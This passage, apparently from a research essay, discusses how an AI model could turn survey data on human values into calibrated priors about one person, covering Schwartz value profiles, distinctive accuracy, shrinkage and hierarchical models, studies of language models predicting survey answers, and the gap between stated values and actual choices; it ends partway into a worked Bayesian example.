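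One proposal is to describe a culture by how many people have each kind of value profile. Schwartz's circle of values gives ten ideal profiles, each with a different value at the top and the others ranked by their distance from it on the circle. Each person is assigned to the profile that best matches their answers, provided that the correlation is at least .50. Everyone else goes into an eleventh group. The method has been applied to two rounds of the European Social Survey.

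Averaging people's values can hide their priorities. The ideal profiles for stimulation and security, for example, are nearly opposite, with a correlation of −.93. If half a country had one profile and half had the other, the average rank of every value would lie between 4.75 and 6, so people there would seem to have hardly any priorities. Power would be the most important value on average, although nobody ranked it first.

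The argument against relying on averages is strong, but sorting people into ten types has drawbacks too. Ranking values loses the information about how much more one matters than another, and someone midway between two types has to be put in one of them. The useful part of the proposal for the receptionist is its emphasis on the whole distribution, because a prior needs a spread as well as an average.

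Countries differ in how much their citizens disagree. *Worldwide divergence of values* measures this by how far individual ratings lie from the national average. Disagreement seems to be growing in some countries and shrinking in others, with no general trend. An assistant would therefore need a recent figure for each country.

### The ranking most cultures share

When Schwartz and Bardi averaged the national samples, benevolence came first, followed by self-direction and universalism. Security and conformity came next, then achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. On average, teachers in 56 countries and students in 54 ranked the values in nearly the same order. In 83% of all the samples, the average profile correlated at .80 or more with the shared one.

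The main exceptions were the black African samples, where people on average ranked conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Schwartz and Bardi suggest this may be because large, crowded households need more rules and leave children less privacy, but they did not test this explanation. They also suggest that societies generally encourage benevolence because groups depend on cooperation, and discourage the pursuit of power because it often harms others.

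A shared ranking makes individual profiles easy to misread. Schwartz and Bardi give the example of a man who scores 99 for neuroticism and 105 for conscientiousness on a personality test. Compared with most people, he is high in neuroticism and low in conscientiousness. His scores alone make him look more conscientious than neurotic, but most people score higher on conscientiousness than on neuroticism.

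American students rated benevolence highest of the ten values, which suggests that they care greatly about the people close to them. But their benevolence rating was only slightly higher than that of students elsewhere. They differed from those students mainly in caring more about achievement and less about universalism.

### Distinctive accuracy

The shared ranking also makes it easy to overrate how well an assistant infers one person's values. Suppose researchers compare the assistant's estimates with the questionnaire scores of the receptionist and a colleague. The profiles below are invented, and higher numbers mean a value matters more to that person.

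| Value | Average person | Receptionist | Colleague |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolence | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Conformity | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Power | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An assistant could score well by guessing the average profile for both women. That guess would correlate at .83 with the receptionist's profile and .90 with her colleague's. If the assistant confused the two women and gave the receptionist her colleague's profile, the correlation would still be .52, even though the guess would be wrong about everything that distinguishes her from the average person.

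Distinctive accuracy is a fairer test because it measures how well an estimate captures a person's differences from the average. To calculate it, researchers can subtract the average profile from both the estimate and the person's real profile, then correlate the two sets of differences. The receptionist's differences are −1 for self-direction and +1 for conformity, and her colleague's are the reverse, so using one woman's profile as the estimate for the other now gives a correlation of −1. Guessing the average profile gets no credit, because subtracting the average leaves no differences to correlate.

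If the assistant notices only that the receptionist respects rules, and raises its estimate for conformity from 4 to 5, the ordinary correlation rises from .83 to .94. That looks like a small improvement on an already good guess. The distinctive correlation, which is .79, is a much better measure of how much the assistant has learned about her.

Researchers also have to choose which average to subtract. If they subtract the world average, the assistant gets credit for knowing what is typical of the receptionist's country, whereas subtracting her country's average gives it credit only for what it has learned about her. Errors in the questionnaire limit the result in either case. With a reliability of .57, even a perfect estimate would correlate only about .75 with her measured differences from the average.

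An assistant that always guesses the average of a person's society will score higher in a test on conventional people than in one on unconventional people. Vader (2025), in *Cultural Normativity Index*, developed a measure of how closely a person resembles that average, on the grounds that members of a culture share its outlook to different degrees.

An assistant with low distinctive accuracy can still give good advice. If nearly everyone in the receptionist's position would help the friend, and she would too, an assistant that assumes this will advise her well. But it will give bad advice to people who differ from the average, and its developers may not notice unless they test for distinctive accuracy.

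### Language models with demographic descriptions

A language model can make group-based guesses without being given survey data. Researchers often give it a persona, such as a 45-year-old woman who works in a Polish hospital, and ask it to answer as that person would. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) point out that demographic and personality traits are only indirect proxies for the values that shape people's answers.

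In one study, researchers wrote persona descriptions from survey answers about core cultural values. They sampled value profiles from each country's population, had language models answer as those personas, and combined the answers to predict the country's responses. This method reduced prediction error across countries, most of all for populations underrepresented in the models' training data.

This is evidence that value data can predict populations better than demographic descriptions can. It doesn't show how accurately either kind of persona predicts one person, because errors about individuals can cancel out in a national total. The method also starts from survey answers about values, which the assistant doesn't have for the receptionist.

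Demographic personas can also make groups look more uniform than they are. Suppose a model gives everyone with the same description the average answer for that group, and the descriptions explain 10% of the variance. The standard deviation of the simulated answers would be only 32% of the real one (the square root of 0.10). The simulated hospital staff would all agree about rules, even though real staff don't. Abels and colleagues added a calibration step that makes the answers more varied while preserving the estimated opinions. They report that the resulting distributions closely matched human diversity.

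More varied answers help simulate a population, but they don't make a guess about one person more accurate. If the assistant assumed that the receptionist had the same values as a randomly chosen member of her group, its typical error would be about 41% larger than if it guessed the group average.

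## How can survey data become a prior about one person?

A group average is only a single guess about the receptionist. To turn a survey into a prior, an assistant also needs to know how much people differ on each value and which values tend to go together. When she says something about rules, the assistant can then use the spread to decide how far to move its estimate of how much she values them, and the correlations to decide how far to move its estimates of her other values.

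### Shrinking a noisy score

Suppose the receptionist has filled in a questionnaire and scored 1.5 points above the mean for conformity–rules, on a scale with a reliability of .6. The best estimate of her real level is lower than her score:

estimate = mean + reliability × (score − mean)

That puts her 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 points above the mean. The correction makes sense because 40% of the variation in scores is error, and most people with high scores have had errors that raised them. She could be as strict as her score suggests, but there are more people closer to the mean whose answers could have come out high that day.

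Shrinkage also makes the estimate more precise. With a reliability of .6, the typical error falls from 0.63 standard deviations of the scores to 0.49 (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4). Suppose again that she is British and her answers match the national averages Oeschger and colleagues reported. Her answers alone put the gap between benevolence and conformity at −0.3 to 2.9 points. If the two values don't correlate, adding the prior narrows the range to about 0.1 to 2.5, so she very probably cares more about the people close to her than about conforming.

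This precision comes from pulling estimates toward the mean, which makes them too moderate, on average, for unusual people. Among everyone who scores 1.5 points above the mean, the average real level is 0.9 above it, so an estimate of 0.9 is right on average. But people whose real level is 1.5 above the mean also get an average estimate of 0.9, which is too low. Better measurement reduces this error, and with a reliability of .9 their average estimate would be 1.35.

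### One value as evidence about another

A correlation lets the assistant learn about a value that nobody has mentioned. If both values have bell-shaped distributions, and positions are in standard deviations from the mean:

expected position on value B = correlation × position on value A

remaining variance of value B = 1 − correlation²

Suppose that conformity–rules and its opposite on Schwartz's circle, self-direction in action, correlate at −.5. If the assistant learns that the receptionist is one standard deviation above average on self-direction, her expected position on conformity–rules moves from 0 to −0.5, and the variance of that estimate falls from 1 to 0.75. The chance that she is below average on conformity–rules rises from 50% to about 72%, which is useful, but the estimate's standard deviation is still 0.87, so the assistant is almost as uncertain as before about her exact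 position.

In practice, the self-direction score would be noisy. If it is one standard deviation above the mean and has a reliability of .6, the estimate for conformity–rules moves to −0.39 and its variance falls only to 0.85. Even with a correlated prior, knowing how much someone respects rules probably wouldn't help much in estimating their loyalty to friends, because the circle doesn't link the two closely.

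Correlations from a survey need correcting before they go into a prior. Random error weakens them. If two scores with reliabilities of .6 correlate at −.3, the estimated correlation between the values themselves is −.5. Centring makes each person's scores add up to zero, which creates negative correlations. Ten unrelated values with equal spreads would correlate at about −.11 after centring.

A prior can also get every average and spread right but miss the correlations between answers. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained language models to simulate answers to the 21-item ESS values scale. One method predicted the answer to each question separately. Their own used a second model to learn which answers the same person tends to give together, then reweighted complete simulated questionnaires until the totals for each question were correct.

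In countries that the models hadn't seen in training, both methods matched the distribution of answers to each question equally well. But with one of the two language models tested, the question-by-question method was off by an average of .49 in Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly answers to related questions correlate, while the combined method was off by .03. An assistant using the people simulated question by question would wrongly conclude that one benevolence answer is a poor predictor of another.

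Learning these links may not require a very large survey. When Huang and colleagues trained models on only 1,000 respondents and tested them on new values, the average errors in alpha were .41 and .07. But these tests covered links between questions about the same value. Links between different values are weaker and probably harder to learn.

### One population, or groups within it

The simplest approach is to use one broad prior for everyone. For ten values, this prior needs ten means, ten spreads and 45 correlations, which a large survey can provide. It doesn't use the receptionist's age or job, so the assistant has to learn everything distinctive about her from what she says.

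The main danger is a prior whose spread is too narrow. With a reliability of .6, the assistant should move 60% of the way from the mean to her score. If the prior's spread is half the true spread, the assistant will move only 27% of the way, and her score of 1.5 will become an estimate of 0.4 instead of 0.9. If the spread is too wide, the assistant will take noisy answers too literally, but further answers can correct this quickly.

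A hierarchical model adds group terms. The receptionist's expected profile is then the population average, plus adjustments for groups such as her country and occupation, and the model keeps a separate spread for how people differ within those groups. It also shrinks the group averages themselves, because a survey may include very few people from some groups:

weight on the group's own average = (*n* × variance between groups) / (*n* × variance between groups + variance within groups)

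Here *n* is the number of respondents in the group. If groups account for 10% of the variance and the survey includes nine hospital receptionists, the weight is one half, so the model estimates the receptionists' average as midway between the average of those nine responses and the population average. With 90 receptionists, the weight would be about .91. The model's initial estimates for small minorities may therefore be too close to the population average, and the only good remedy is to survey more of them.

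Country and similar facts explain so little of the variation in values that group terms should usually make only a modest difference. A hierarchical model does harm if it exaggerates group differences, which happens when developers ask a language model to supply them instead of calculating them from survey answers.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B, only people's demographic details and asked how those people would answer survey questions. On 16 World Values Survey questions in 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than a baseline fitted to real answers. In American data, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

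If groups explained 67% of the variance, the standard deviation within a group would be only 57% of that in the whole population. An assistant that believed this would be far too sure of the receptionist's views before she had said anything. The larger models exaggerated this share at least as much as the smallest one. Chen and colleagues tested only demographic prompts, so models trained on survey data might still give better priors.

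### Types of people

A single bell curve works badly for a divided population, because it gives the highest probability to a middle position that perhaps few people hold. A mixture model instead describes several types of people. Each type has an average profile, a spread around it and a starting probability equal to its share of the population. The assistant can give the receptionist, say, a 70% chance of belonging to one type and a 30% chance of belonging to another, then revise those figures during the conversation.

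*EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether AI systems can adapt to different users' values, uses a much cruder version. It sorts about 94,000 World Values Survey respondents into four types by whether they fall above or below the midpoint on two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (putting economic security first) to self-expression.

If the two scores are independent and normally distributed, more than a third of people are within a quarter of a standard deviation of a dividing line, so small errors could easily put them in the wrong type. A mixture would give such people substantial probabilities for both neighbouring types.

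The types also depend on which dimensions researchers choose. According to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), these two dimensions capture differences between countries in attitudes towards religion, authority, family and politics. They may not be the best way to distinguish two colleagues in the same hospital. A model with only a few types will usually merge a rare type into a larger, similar one, since five unusual people in a sample of 1,000 have little effect on how well the model fits.

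### Survey respondents as candidates

The fourth construction treats each survey respondent as one possible profile for the receptionist, so it needs no types or bell curves. Each respondent starts with a weight that reflects the population. When she answers a question, respondents who answered similarly gain weight and the others lose it. The method keeps unusual combinations, such as a strict attitude to rules with a strong love of adventure, if at least one respondent had them.

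Each candidate's scores contain measurement error. On the 21-item ESS scale, with an average reliability of .57, measured scores vary about 1.3 times as much as people's real values, so a prior made from raw scores is too wide. The survey can also run out of candidates who match the person on every answer. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and twenty have over a million, more than any survey has respondents. The assistant therefore has to look for people who answered similarly instead of identically, and the results depend on how it defines similarity.

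Unrepresentative samples affect all four constructions, but the effect is easiest to see here. A prior built from the mostly student sample that first tested Schwartz's nineteen values, for example, would contain plenty of 20-year-olds and few hospital receptionists near retirement. Giving the older respondents more weight would help. The reweighting step that Huang and colleagues used could do this without breaking the links between answers, because it changes only how much each complete questionnaire counts. But no weighting can add people the survey missed completely. If nobody from a small religious community took part, none of the candidates will have its typical profile.

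### A test on 93,279 people

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this idea against a language model in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* They turned the World Values Survey answers of 93,279 people into a dataset called IndieValueCatalog, rewriting 253 questions as plain statements such as "I feel very secure these days." A detailed version has 929 statements and keeps the degrees of agreement, while a simpler version has 567 and mostly distinguishes only the two sides of each question.

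Each split of the data holds out 39 questions. The model reads a sample of one person's statements on other questions, then predicts which statement that person would choose on each held-out question. With the two-sided statements, random guessing would be right slightly less than half the time.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, given only the person's demographics | 60% |
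| GPT-4o, given 200 of the person's statements | 63% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65% |
| The survey respondents most similar to the person | 74% |
| An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the survey | 75% |

No untrained language model did better than always guessing the most common answer worldwide, which uses no information about the person. GPT-4o's 63% was below that baseline, so the score alone doesn't show that it learned much about each person.

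Similar respondents' answers did help predict the individual's. They raised accuracy from 65% to 74%, which removes about a quarter of the errors made by predicting the majority answer. That still leaves many errors, given how much information the method had about each person, though some may come from careless or changeable answers that nobody could predict.

### Why similar people beat the language model

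The method based on similar respondents used their actual answers to each held-out question, while GPT-4o had to estimate from general knowledge how common each answer was and how it related to the person's other opinions. The small model slightly outperformed the similar respondents after it was trained on the survey, so GPT-4o probably lacked the right data more than it lacked reasoning ability.

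Language models have also had trouble using personal information. *ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gave four models 232 World Values Survey answers from each of 100 people and tested how well the models predicted each person's remaining answers. Three of the four did better with only the three answers most relevant to each question than with all 232. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 40% with three answers and 30% with all of them. Turning the answers into a life story and prompting the model to consider the person's thinking, feelings and behaviour separately raised its accuracy to 45%.

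A language model that predicts a person's survey answers may sometimes do little more than match words. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) used surveys about automated and light electric vehicles to compare three language models with a simple method, which finds the most similarly worded question and uses the person's answer to it. The models were usually more accurate, but their accuracy fell as the share of known answers shrank, and in one survey they became no better than the simple method.

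Finding similar people in a table of answers resembles collaborative filtering, a method shops and streaming services use to recommend things. *Aplaud* (2026), which adapts language models to individual survey respondents, argues that this method suits surveys poorly because it ignores the meaning of the questions and because everyone answers the same ones. The second objection is hard to reconcile with the 74%, which came entirely from patterns in people's answers.

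The first objection is serious for the receptionist, however. No survey has asked thousands of people whether they would open a friend's test result tonight, so there are no answers to copy. A language model can at least estimate which survey items are relevant to her question.

Similar respondents would also help less in a short conversation. After five yes-or-no answers, if each question splits people evenly and the answers are unrelated, about 2,900 of the 93,279 respondents would still match on all five. Their average would be a better starting point than the world average, but it would still be an average over thousands of people. The ValueSim results likewise suggest that learning about one person takes many answers, since accuracy improved most over the first hundred or so known answers.

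### Newer models and unequal accuracy

The closest test of a newer model is *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the profiles of 480 people from 12 countries, hid the answers on one whole subject at a time, such as religion or migration, and asked the model to fill them in. It scored 52.1% with profiles in the style of IndieValueCatalog, and 57.4% when 14 specialised AI agents first summarised the person's answers on each subject.

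These figures are lower than GPT-4o's, but the task was harder because the model saw none of the person's answers on the hidden subject. The scoring also differed, since a prediction counted as right if it fell in the same range as the person's answer. The researchers didn't compare Gemini's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer, so the results don't show whether Gemini had learned more about these people than that answer alone would reveal. The strongest current models are more capable than the ones tested and may do better.

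In these results, demographic details helped more when the model knew less about the person. Removing them cut accuracy on a hidden subject from 57.4% to 54.8%, but made almost no difference when the model had the person's full profile (90.8% against 90.5%). A sensible prior likewise gives group membership less weight as the assistant learns more about the person.

An average can also hide large differences between groups. Jiang and colleagues measure these with an inequity index, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across demographic groups. A model that is 65% accurate in every region has an index of 0, while one that is 75% accurate in half the regions and 55% accurate in the rest has the same average but an index of 10. Jiang and colleagues found that language models predicted some groups' values better than others'.

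Average accuracy can rise without the results becoming fairer. In the Gemini test, the expert summaries raised accuracy by 13.7 points for British respondents but only 1.0 for Kenyans and 0.1 for Egyptians. The same calculation across the 12 countries gives an index of 4.2 points before the summaries and 6.3 after them. The summaries helped in every country, but they helped most in some of the countries where the model was already fairly accurate.

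A model that guesses at random scores close to 0 on the index because it is equally bad for everyone, so a score near 0 doesn't mean the model is accurate. Some groups are also harder to predict because their members disagree more. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was lower where answers were more varied, with a correlation of −.58. A fairer comparison would measure how much more accurate a model is than always guessing each group's most common answer.

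### Checking whether the prior is calibrated

A prior is calibrated if answers that it gives a 70% chance are right about 70% of the time. Developers can check this on respondents whose answers they didn't use to build the prior. They can also check whether its 95% ranges contain about 95% of those respondents. If the prior's spread is half what it should be, those ranges will contain only about 67%.

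The check has to add the questionnaire's measurement error to the prior before predicting the left-out respondents' scores, because the prior describes people's real values and the scores are only noisy measures of them. Without this step, if the reliability is .57, a good 95% range for real values will contain only about 86% of the scores, and a developer who widened the prior to fix this would make the prior worse.

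Developers can't choose between constructions on calibration alone, because a prior that gave everybody the same population-wide probabilities would be perfectly calibrated but would never distinguish one person from another. They also need a measure such as the log score, which improves as the prior gives a higher probability to the answer the person chose. Chen and colleagues used scores of this kind and found that the language models gave people's real answers a lower probability than the baseline did.

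Developers should repeat every check separately for each group. Suppose a prior's 95% ranges contain 97% of people in the majority but only 77% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. Overall, the ranges contain 95% of people, so the prior passes, even though its ranges miss nearly one in four members of the minority.

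## Do people's stated values match their choices?

A prior that predicts survey answers almost perfectly could still mislead an assistant about what the receptionist will do. The tests described so far mostly compared one set of answers with another, but she has to act, and her action will affect a real friend. An assistant therefore needs to know how closely people's actions follow the values they report.

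### How strong the link is

Researchers usually study this by correlating people's scores on each value with how often they do things that express it. For tradition, one such behaviour is attending religious ceremonies. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, ran three studies of common, recurrent behaviours. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction related moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. This weakest group includes conformity and benevolence, the two values that matter most for the receptionist's decision.

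Even these results may overstate the link between values and behaviour, because most studies rely on people's own accounts of what they do. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* notes that values correlate more closely with self-reported behaviour than with actual behaviour or other people's reports of it. People want to appear consistent and look good, so someone who has just called tradition very important may be quicker to remember going to a ceremony.

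The behaviour questions can also be very general. A study that asks whether people value kindness and then whether they often act kindly may only be measuring two parts of their self-image. For this reason, *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* suggests that even the weak to moderate links between values and behaviour in the literature may be overestimates.

In *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, Feldman, Chao and colleagues studied both attitudes and observed behaviour. They first combined 12 samples totalling 105,928 people, most of whom had judged how wrong or acceptable it was to do things like dodge a fare or take a bribe. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) correlated at .31 with tolerance of such acts, conservation at −.26 and self-transcendence at −.25. About 97% of the participants came from the European Social Survey and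 the World Values Survey, which asked only three or four questions about these acts.

The researchers then gave 135 online workers in India a chance to cheat. The workers earned ten cents for completing a survey that included the 21-item values scale. The researchers told them that the survey had European Union funding, that EU residents would get an extra two cents, and that nobody could check where they were, although the researchers could. Falsely claiming to live in the EU correlated at .20 with self-enhancement and at −.20 with conservation.

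The drop from .31 to .20 may not reflect a gap between talk and action, because the two figures aren't directly comparable. Feldman and colleagues corrected only the first for measurement error. The second is also imprecise because it comes from only 135 people, with a 95% range of about .03 to .36.

Both correlations are too weak to predict one person's behaviour well. If value scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, someone who scores above average on a value has a 60% chance of being above average on behaviour that correlates with it at .31, and a 56% chance if the correlation is .20. Without the value score, the chance would be 50%.

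Larger datasets suggest that the direction of the link between values and behaviour is reliable for some values. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, 2024) analysed data on 176,216 people in 78 countries. People with motives focused on others generally reported more prosocial behaviour and attitudes and fewer antisocial ones. People with self-focused motives tended to report more of both, so an assistant that learns someone wants power shouldn't conclude that they rarely help others.

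The same pattern appears when people divide points between themselves and someone else. In *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*, Nezlek (2024) gave 1,655 university students this kind of task and a values questionnaire. Students who made prosocial choices scored higher on benevolence, universalism and conformity, while the others scored higher on hedonism and achievement. But these are differences between group averages, and dividing points is much easier than giving up a day's pay for a friend.

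### Why some values predict behaviour poorly

Strong norms are one likely reason that people's stated values don't always match their choices. If nearly everyone in a hospital obeys the privacy rule, staff who care about rules and staff who don't will behave the same way. *When Does Behavior Reflect Personal Values?* (박, 2012) found that the link between people's values and their behaviour weakened as they perceived more pressure from norms.

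Breaking a norm that most people follow can reveal a lot about a person's values, even though following it reveals little. Suppose 98% of strict employees and 92% of lenient ones would refuse to open a friend's record, and an assistant initially gives a 50% chance that the receptionist is strict. If she refuses, that chance rises only to about 52%. If she opens the record, it falls to 20%. A study would still find only a weak correlation between strictness and choice, because so few people open the record.

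People also need an opportunity to act on a value. A receptionist who works fixed shifts and looks after her children may love adventure but have had none for years. She also has to notice that a value is relevant. According to *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, values may affect behaviour only when something in the situation activates them. If she has a queue at the desk and a friend on the phone, she might not think about patients' privacy.

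Another problem is that a value covers many situations, while a study often measures only one act. Feldman and colleagues give this as a reason why their correlations were weaker for cheating than for attitudes. Averaging over several acts should help:

correlation with the average of *k* acts = *r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *a*))

Here *r* is the value's correlation with a single act and *a* is the average correlation between the acts. If both are .2, the value's correlation with an average of ten acts is .38. So a questionnaire might predict the receptionist's general conduct over a year fairly well but be bad at predicting what she will do tonight.

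The act may also have less to do with the value than researchers expect. In the cheating study, self-transcendence didn't reliably predict who lied. Feldman and colleagues had expected it to matter less than conservation, because the lie broke a norm without harming anyone in particular. Likewise, the receptionist may care a great deal about patients but believe she harms none of them by looking if her friend has asked her to.

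The link also seems stronger for the values a person cares about most. In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues followed samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults. Highly important values correlated significantly more strongly than less important ones with behaviour one and two years later. An assistant could therefore trust a value at the top of someone's profile more than the order of the values in the middle.

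### Imagined and real dilemmas

Asking about a specific dilemma avoids the problem of breadth, but people may still misjudge what they would do. FeldmanHall and colleagues tested this in *What we say and what we do* (2012). Over a series of trials, participants could keep up to £20 or give up some of it to reduce the painful electric shocks another person would receive. People were much more willing to keep the money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical.

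Missing detail may explain part of that gap. In their second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues found that hypothetical answers moved closer to the real choices as people were given more information about the situation. One of the details that mattered was how salient the personal gain was. "Would you hurt someone for money?" describes the same trade-off as the experiment, but it leaves out the sum, the strength of the shock and that a small payment reduces the pain without ending it. So an assistant that asks the receptionist about a hypothetical friend should include the details that would tempt her, such as how easily she could open the record.

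Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave participants a dilemma in which neither option earned them money. Participants saw a cage with one mouse and a cage with five. A machine was about to shock the five mice unless the participant pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but participants didn't know that. When faced with the actual cages, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% who said they would in a hypothetical version.

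The participants had also answered traditional trolley dilemmas, in which they judged whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several. Their answers did not predict whether they pressed the button, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision.

Plunkett and Greene (2019) replied in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best* that these dilemmas are mainly useful for studying how people think, so predicting behaviour is the wrong test. The experiment was also a hard test for any predictor because each person made only one real choice, most people made the same one, and pain to mice is quite different from human deaths.

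An assistant can't correct for self-flattery just by assuming that everyone is a bit more selfish than they say. In the experiment with money at stake, people did behave worse than the hypothetical answers suggested. In the experiment with mice, people's choices also differed from the hypothetical answers, but they were more willing to harm one animal to spare five, which some people would call better behaviour and others worse.

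### Which evidence should count for more

The main argument for trusting choices is that people have to give something up to make them. The receptionist can call herself a loyal friend without giving up anything, but if she misses a well-paid shift to drive her friend to hospital, she shows that the friendship is worth at least as much to her as the shift. Economists built the theory of revealed preference on this idea, inferring what people want from what they choose.

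The economist Amartya Sen objected in *Rational Fools* (1977) that this theory treats what a person chooses, what they prefer and what makes them better off as the same thing. People sometimes act out of commitment, choosing what they think is right even though they expect to be worse off. Sen also gave the example of a guest who leaves the last apple in a bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. Someone who saw only that choice might conclude that the guest doesn't like apples.

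A choice can also fail to reflect a person's values for other reasons. The receptionist may take an extra shift every Friday out of habit, or because she can't pay the rent without it. She may not know that her friend needed help that evening. Or she may have meant to visit, been too tired to go, and regretted it the next day. An assistant that treats each of these Fridays as evidence that she values money over friendship will misjudge her.

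*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) cites Mindermann and Armstrong's argument that nobody can work out both a person's preferences and how rational they are from behaviour alone. Someone who values money and acts on it may make the same choices as someone who values her friends but always gives in to the temptation of money. More data about their choices won't necessarily tell them apart. An observer also needs an assumption about how people decide.

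People can often say which explanation is right. The receptionist knows whether she regretted missing the visit, and she can describe what she would want if she weren't tired. Liscio and colleagues also rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that "valuing is deliberatively consequential". On this view, someone who values privacy tends to treat an action's effect on privacy as a reason for or against it. If a person chose after weighing such reasons, their explanation of the choice should mention the values behind it.

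However, people flatter themselves when they explain a choice, just as they do when they fill in a questionnaire. "I needed the money for my children" sounds better than "I wanted a new phone." The argument also depends on people having deliberated before they chose. Jonathan Haidt has argued that moral choices come more from intuition than from reasoning. If so, people may construct their reasons afterwards. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge this view but set it aside because they want to support public participation, not model how people make moral decisions.

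Whether to rely on stated values or past choices also depends on the assistant's task. If it has to predict whether the receptionist will take Friday's shift, what she did on past Fridays is excellent evidence, and it hardly matters whether she acted out of habit or greed. If she asks for advice on how to live more in line with her values, an assistant that based its advice on her habits would recommend the behaviour she wants to change.

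### Combining choices with written reasons

Liscio and colleagues based a method on the argument for statements and tested it on a Dutch consultation about energy policy. In 2020, the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked 1,376 people to divide 100 points among six policies, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving energy to the market. Participants could explain each choice in writing, and 876 of them did so at least once, producing 3,229 explanations.

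Annotators marked the values in these texts, and the researchers kept the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. They then tabulated which values were relevant to which policies, counting a value as relevant if at least 20 explanations of that policy mentioned it. The choices-only method scores each value by adding up the points a person gave to the policies it is relevant to, then ranks the values by score.

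Suppose someone gives 60 points to generating energy on a large scale in a few places and 40 to leaving energy to the market. The table links the first policy to cost-effectiveness and nature, and the second to cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation. Cost-effectiveness therefore gets 100 points, nature 60, leadership and cooperation 40 each, and self-determination none.

Suppose the person's only written reason is that large sites would spare the rest of the landscape. This conflicts with the ranking, which puts cost-effectiveness above nature. The method gives priority to the written reason and treats cost-effectiveness as irrelevant to this person's choice of large sites. Cost-effectiveness loses those 60 points and falls to 40, so nature comes first.

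The full method also compares the reasons a person gives for different policies and uses them to break remaining ties. To test it, two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. On the comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the full method matched their judgement 2.64 times as often as a method that used only choices. A method that ignored choices and counted how often a person mentioned each value did nearly as well as the full method.

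This comparison understates how informative choices are. The table lists cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, so the choices-only method ranks it first or joint first for every participant. On average, just over half of the points went to the two most popular policies, which the table links to all five values. Those points add the same amount to every value, so they can't affect the ranking.

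About three quarters of the mentions of leadership came from explanations of why the municipality should take the lead. Choosing that policy ought to be good evidence that someone values leadership, but the table counts that choice no more towards leadership than towards cooperation. On average, leadership ranked first when the researchers used only the written reasons and joint last when they used only the choices. A table that recorded how strongly each policy serves each value might have narrowed the gap between the two rankings.

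The test of accuracy was also weak. The evaluators judged 269 comparisons in common and agreed on only 122 (45%). They had also read the explanations, which may have favoured methods that rely on them. Nobody asked the participants whether their own rankings were right. The method's estimates therefore roughly match those of another reader, but both could be wrong about what the participants value.

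Liscio and colleagues also wanted an AI system to ask the people whose choices and reasons conflicted most whether it had understood their reasons correctly. They simulated this using the annotators' labels as the replies. Selecting people by conflict improved the estimates no more than selecting them at random. This method tended to pick participants who had written little, so some of the apparent conflicts were probably due to missing information.

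### A model with two channels

Instead of always giving priority to one kind of evidence, an assistant can treat statements and choices as two noisy measurements of the same value weight:

what a person says = value weight + bias in statements + random error

what a person chooses = value weight + bias in choices + random error

Self-flattery can bias what people say they value, and habit or lack of money can bias what they choose. These biases are hard to correct because they vary from person to person. Some people flatter themselves more than others, and some have much less money. A bias that was the same for everyone would do little harm, because the assistant could estimate it from other people's data and subtract it.

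Collecting more choices reduces the random error but not a bias that affects all of them:

error variance of *n* choices = variance of the bias between people + (variance of the random error / *n*)

Suppose the error shared by choices made under the same pressure has a variance of 0.5, and the error specific to each choice has a variance of 2. One choice then has an error variance of 2.5, and the average of five choices under that pressure has an error variance of 0.9. Adding more choices under the same pressure can't bring it below 0.5. Five choices under the same pressure are therefore weaker evidence than five under different pressures.

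Suppose the receptionist rates caring for others 6 out of 6, but she took the paid shift in four of the last five cases where she had to choose between a shift and helping someone. If she also rated earning money 6 out of 6, there may be no conflict, since the ratings don't show which she puts first. If she rated earning money much lower, her choices would be harder to reconcile with her ratings.

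To keep the arithmetic short, the assistant considers only three profiles: she mostly puts her own gain first, she gives gain and caring roughly equal weight, or she mostly puts caring first. It takes starting probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% from surveys, and assumes that 20%, 35% and 60% of people with these respective profiles would give the ratings she gave. These assumed percentages allow for self-flattery, which is why even 20% of people who mostly put their own gain first would answer as she did.

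For the choices, the assistant assumes that people with the three profiles would help in 20%, 40% and 70% of such cases. If they were short of money, those figures would fall to 10%, 20% and 40%. All of these figures are invented for the example. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities:

| Evidence | Own gain first | Roughly equal | Caring first |
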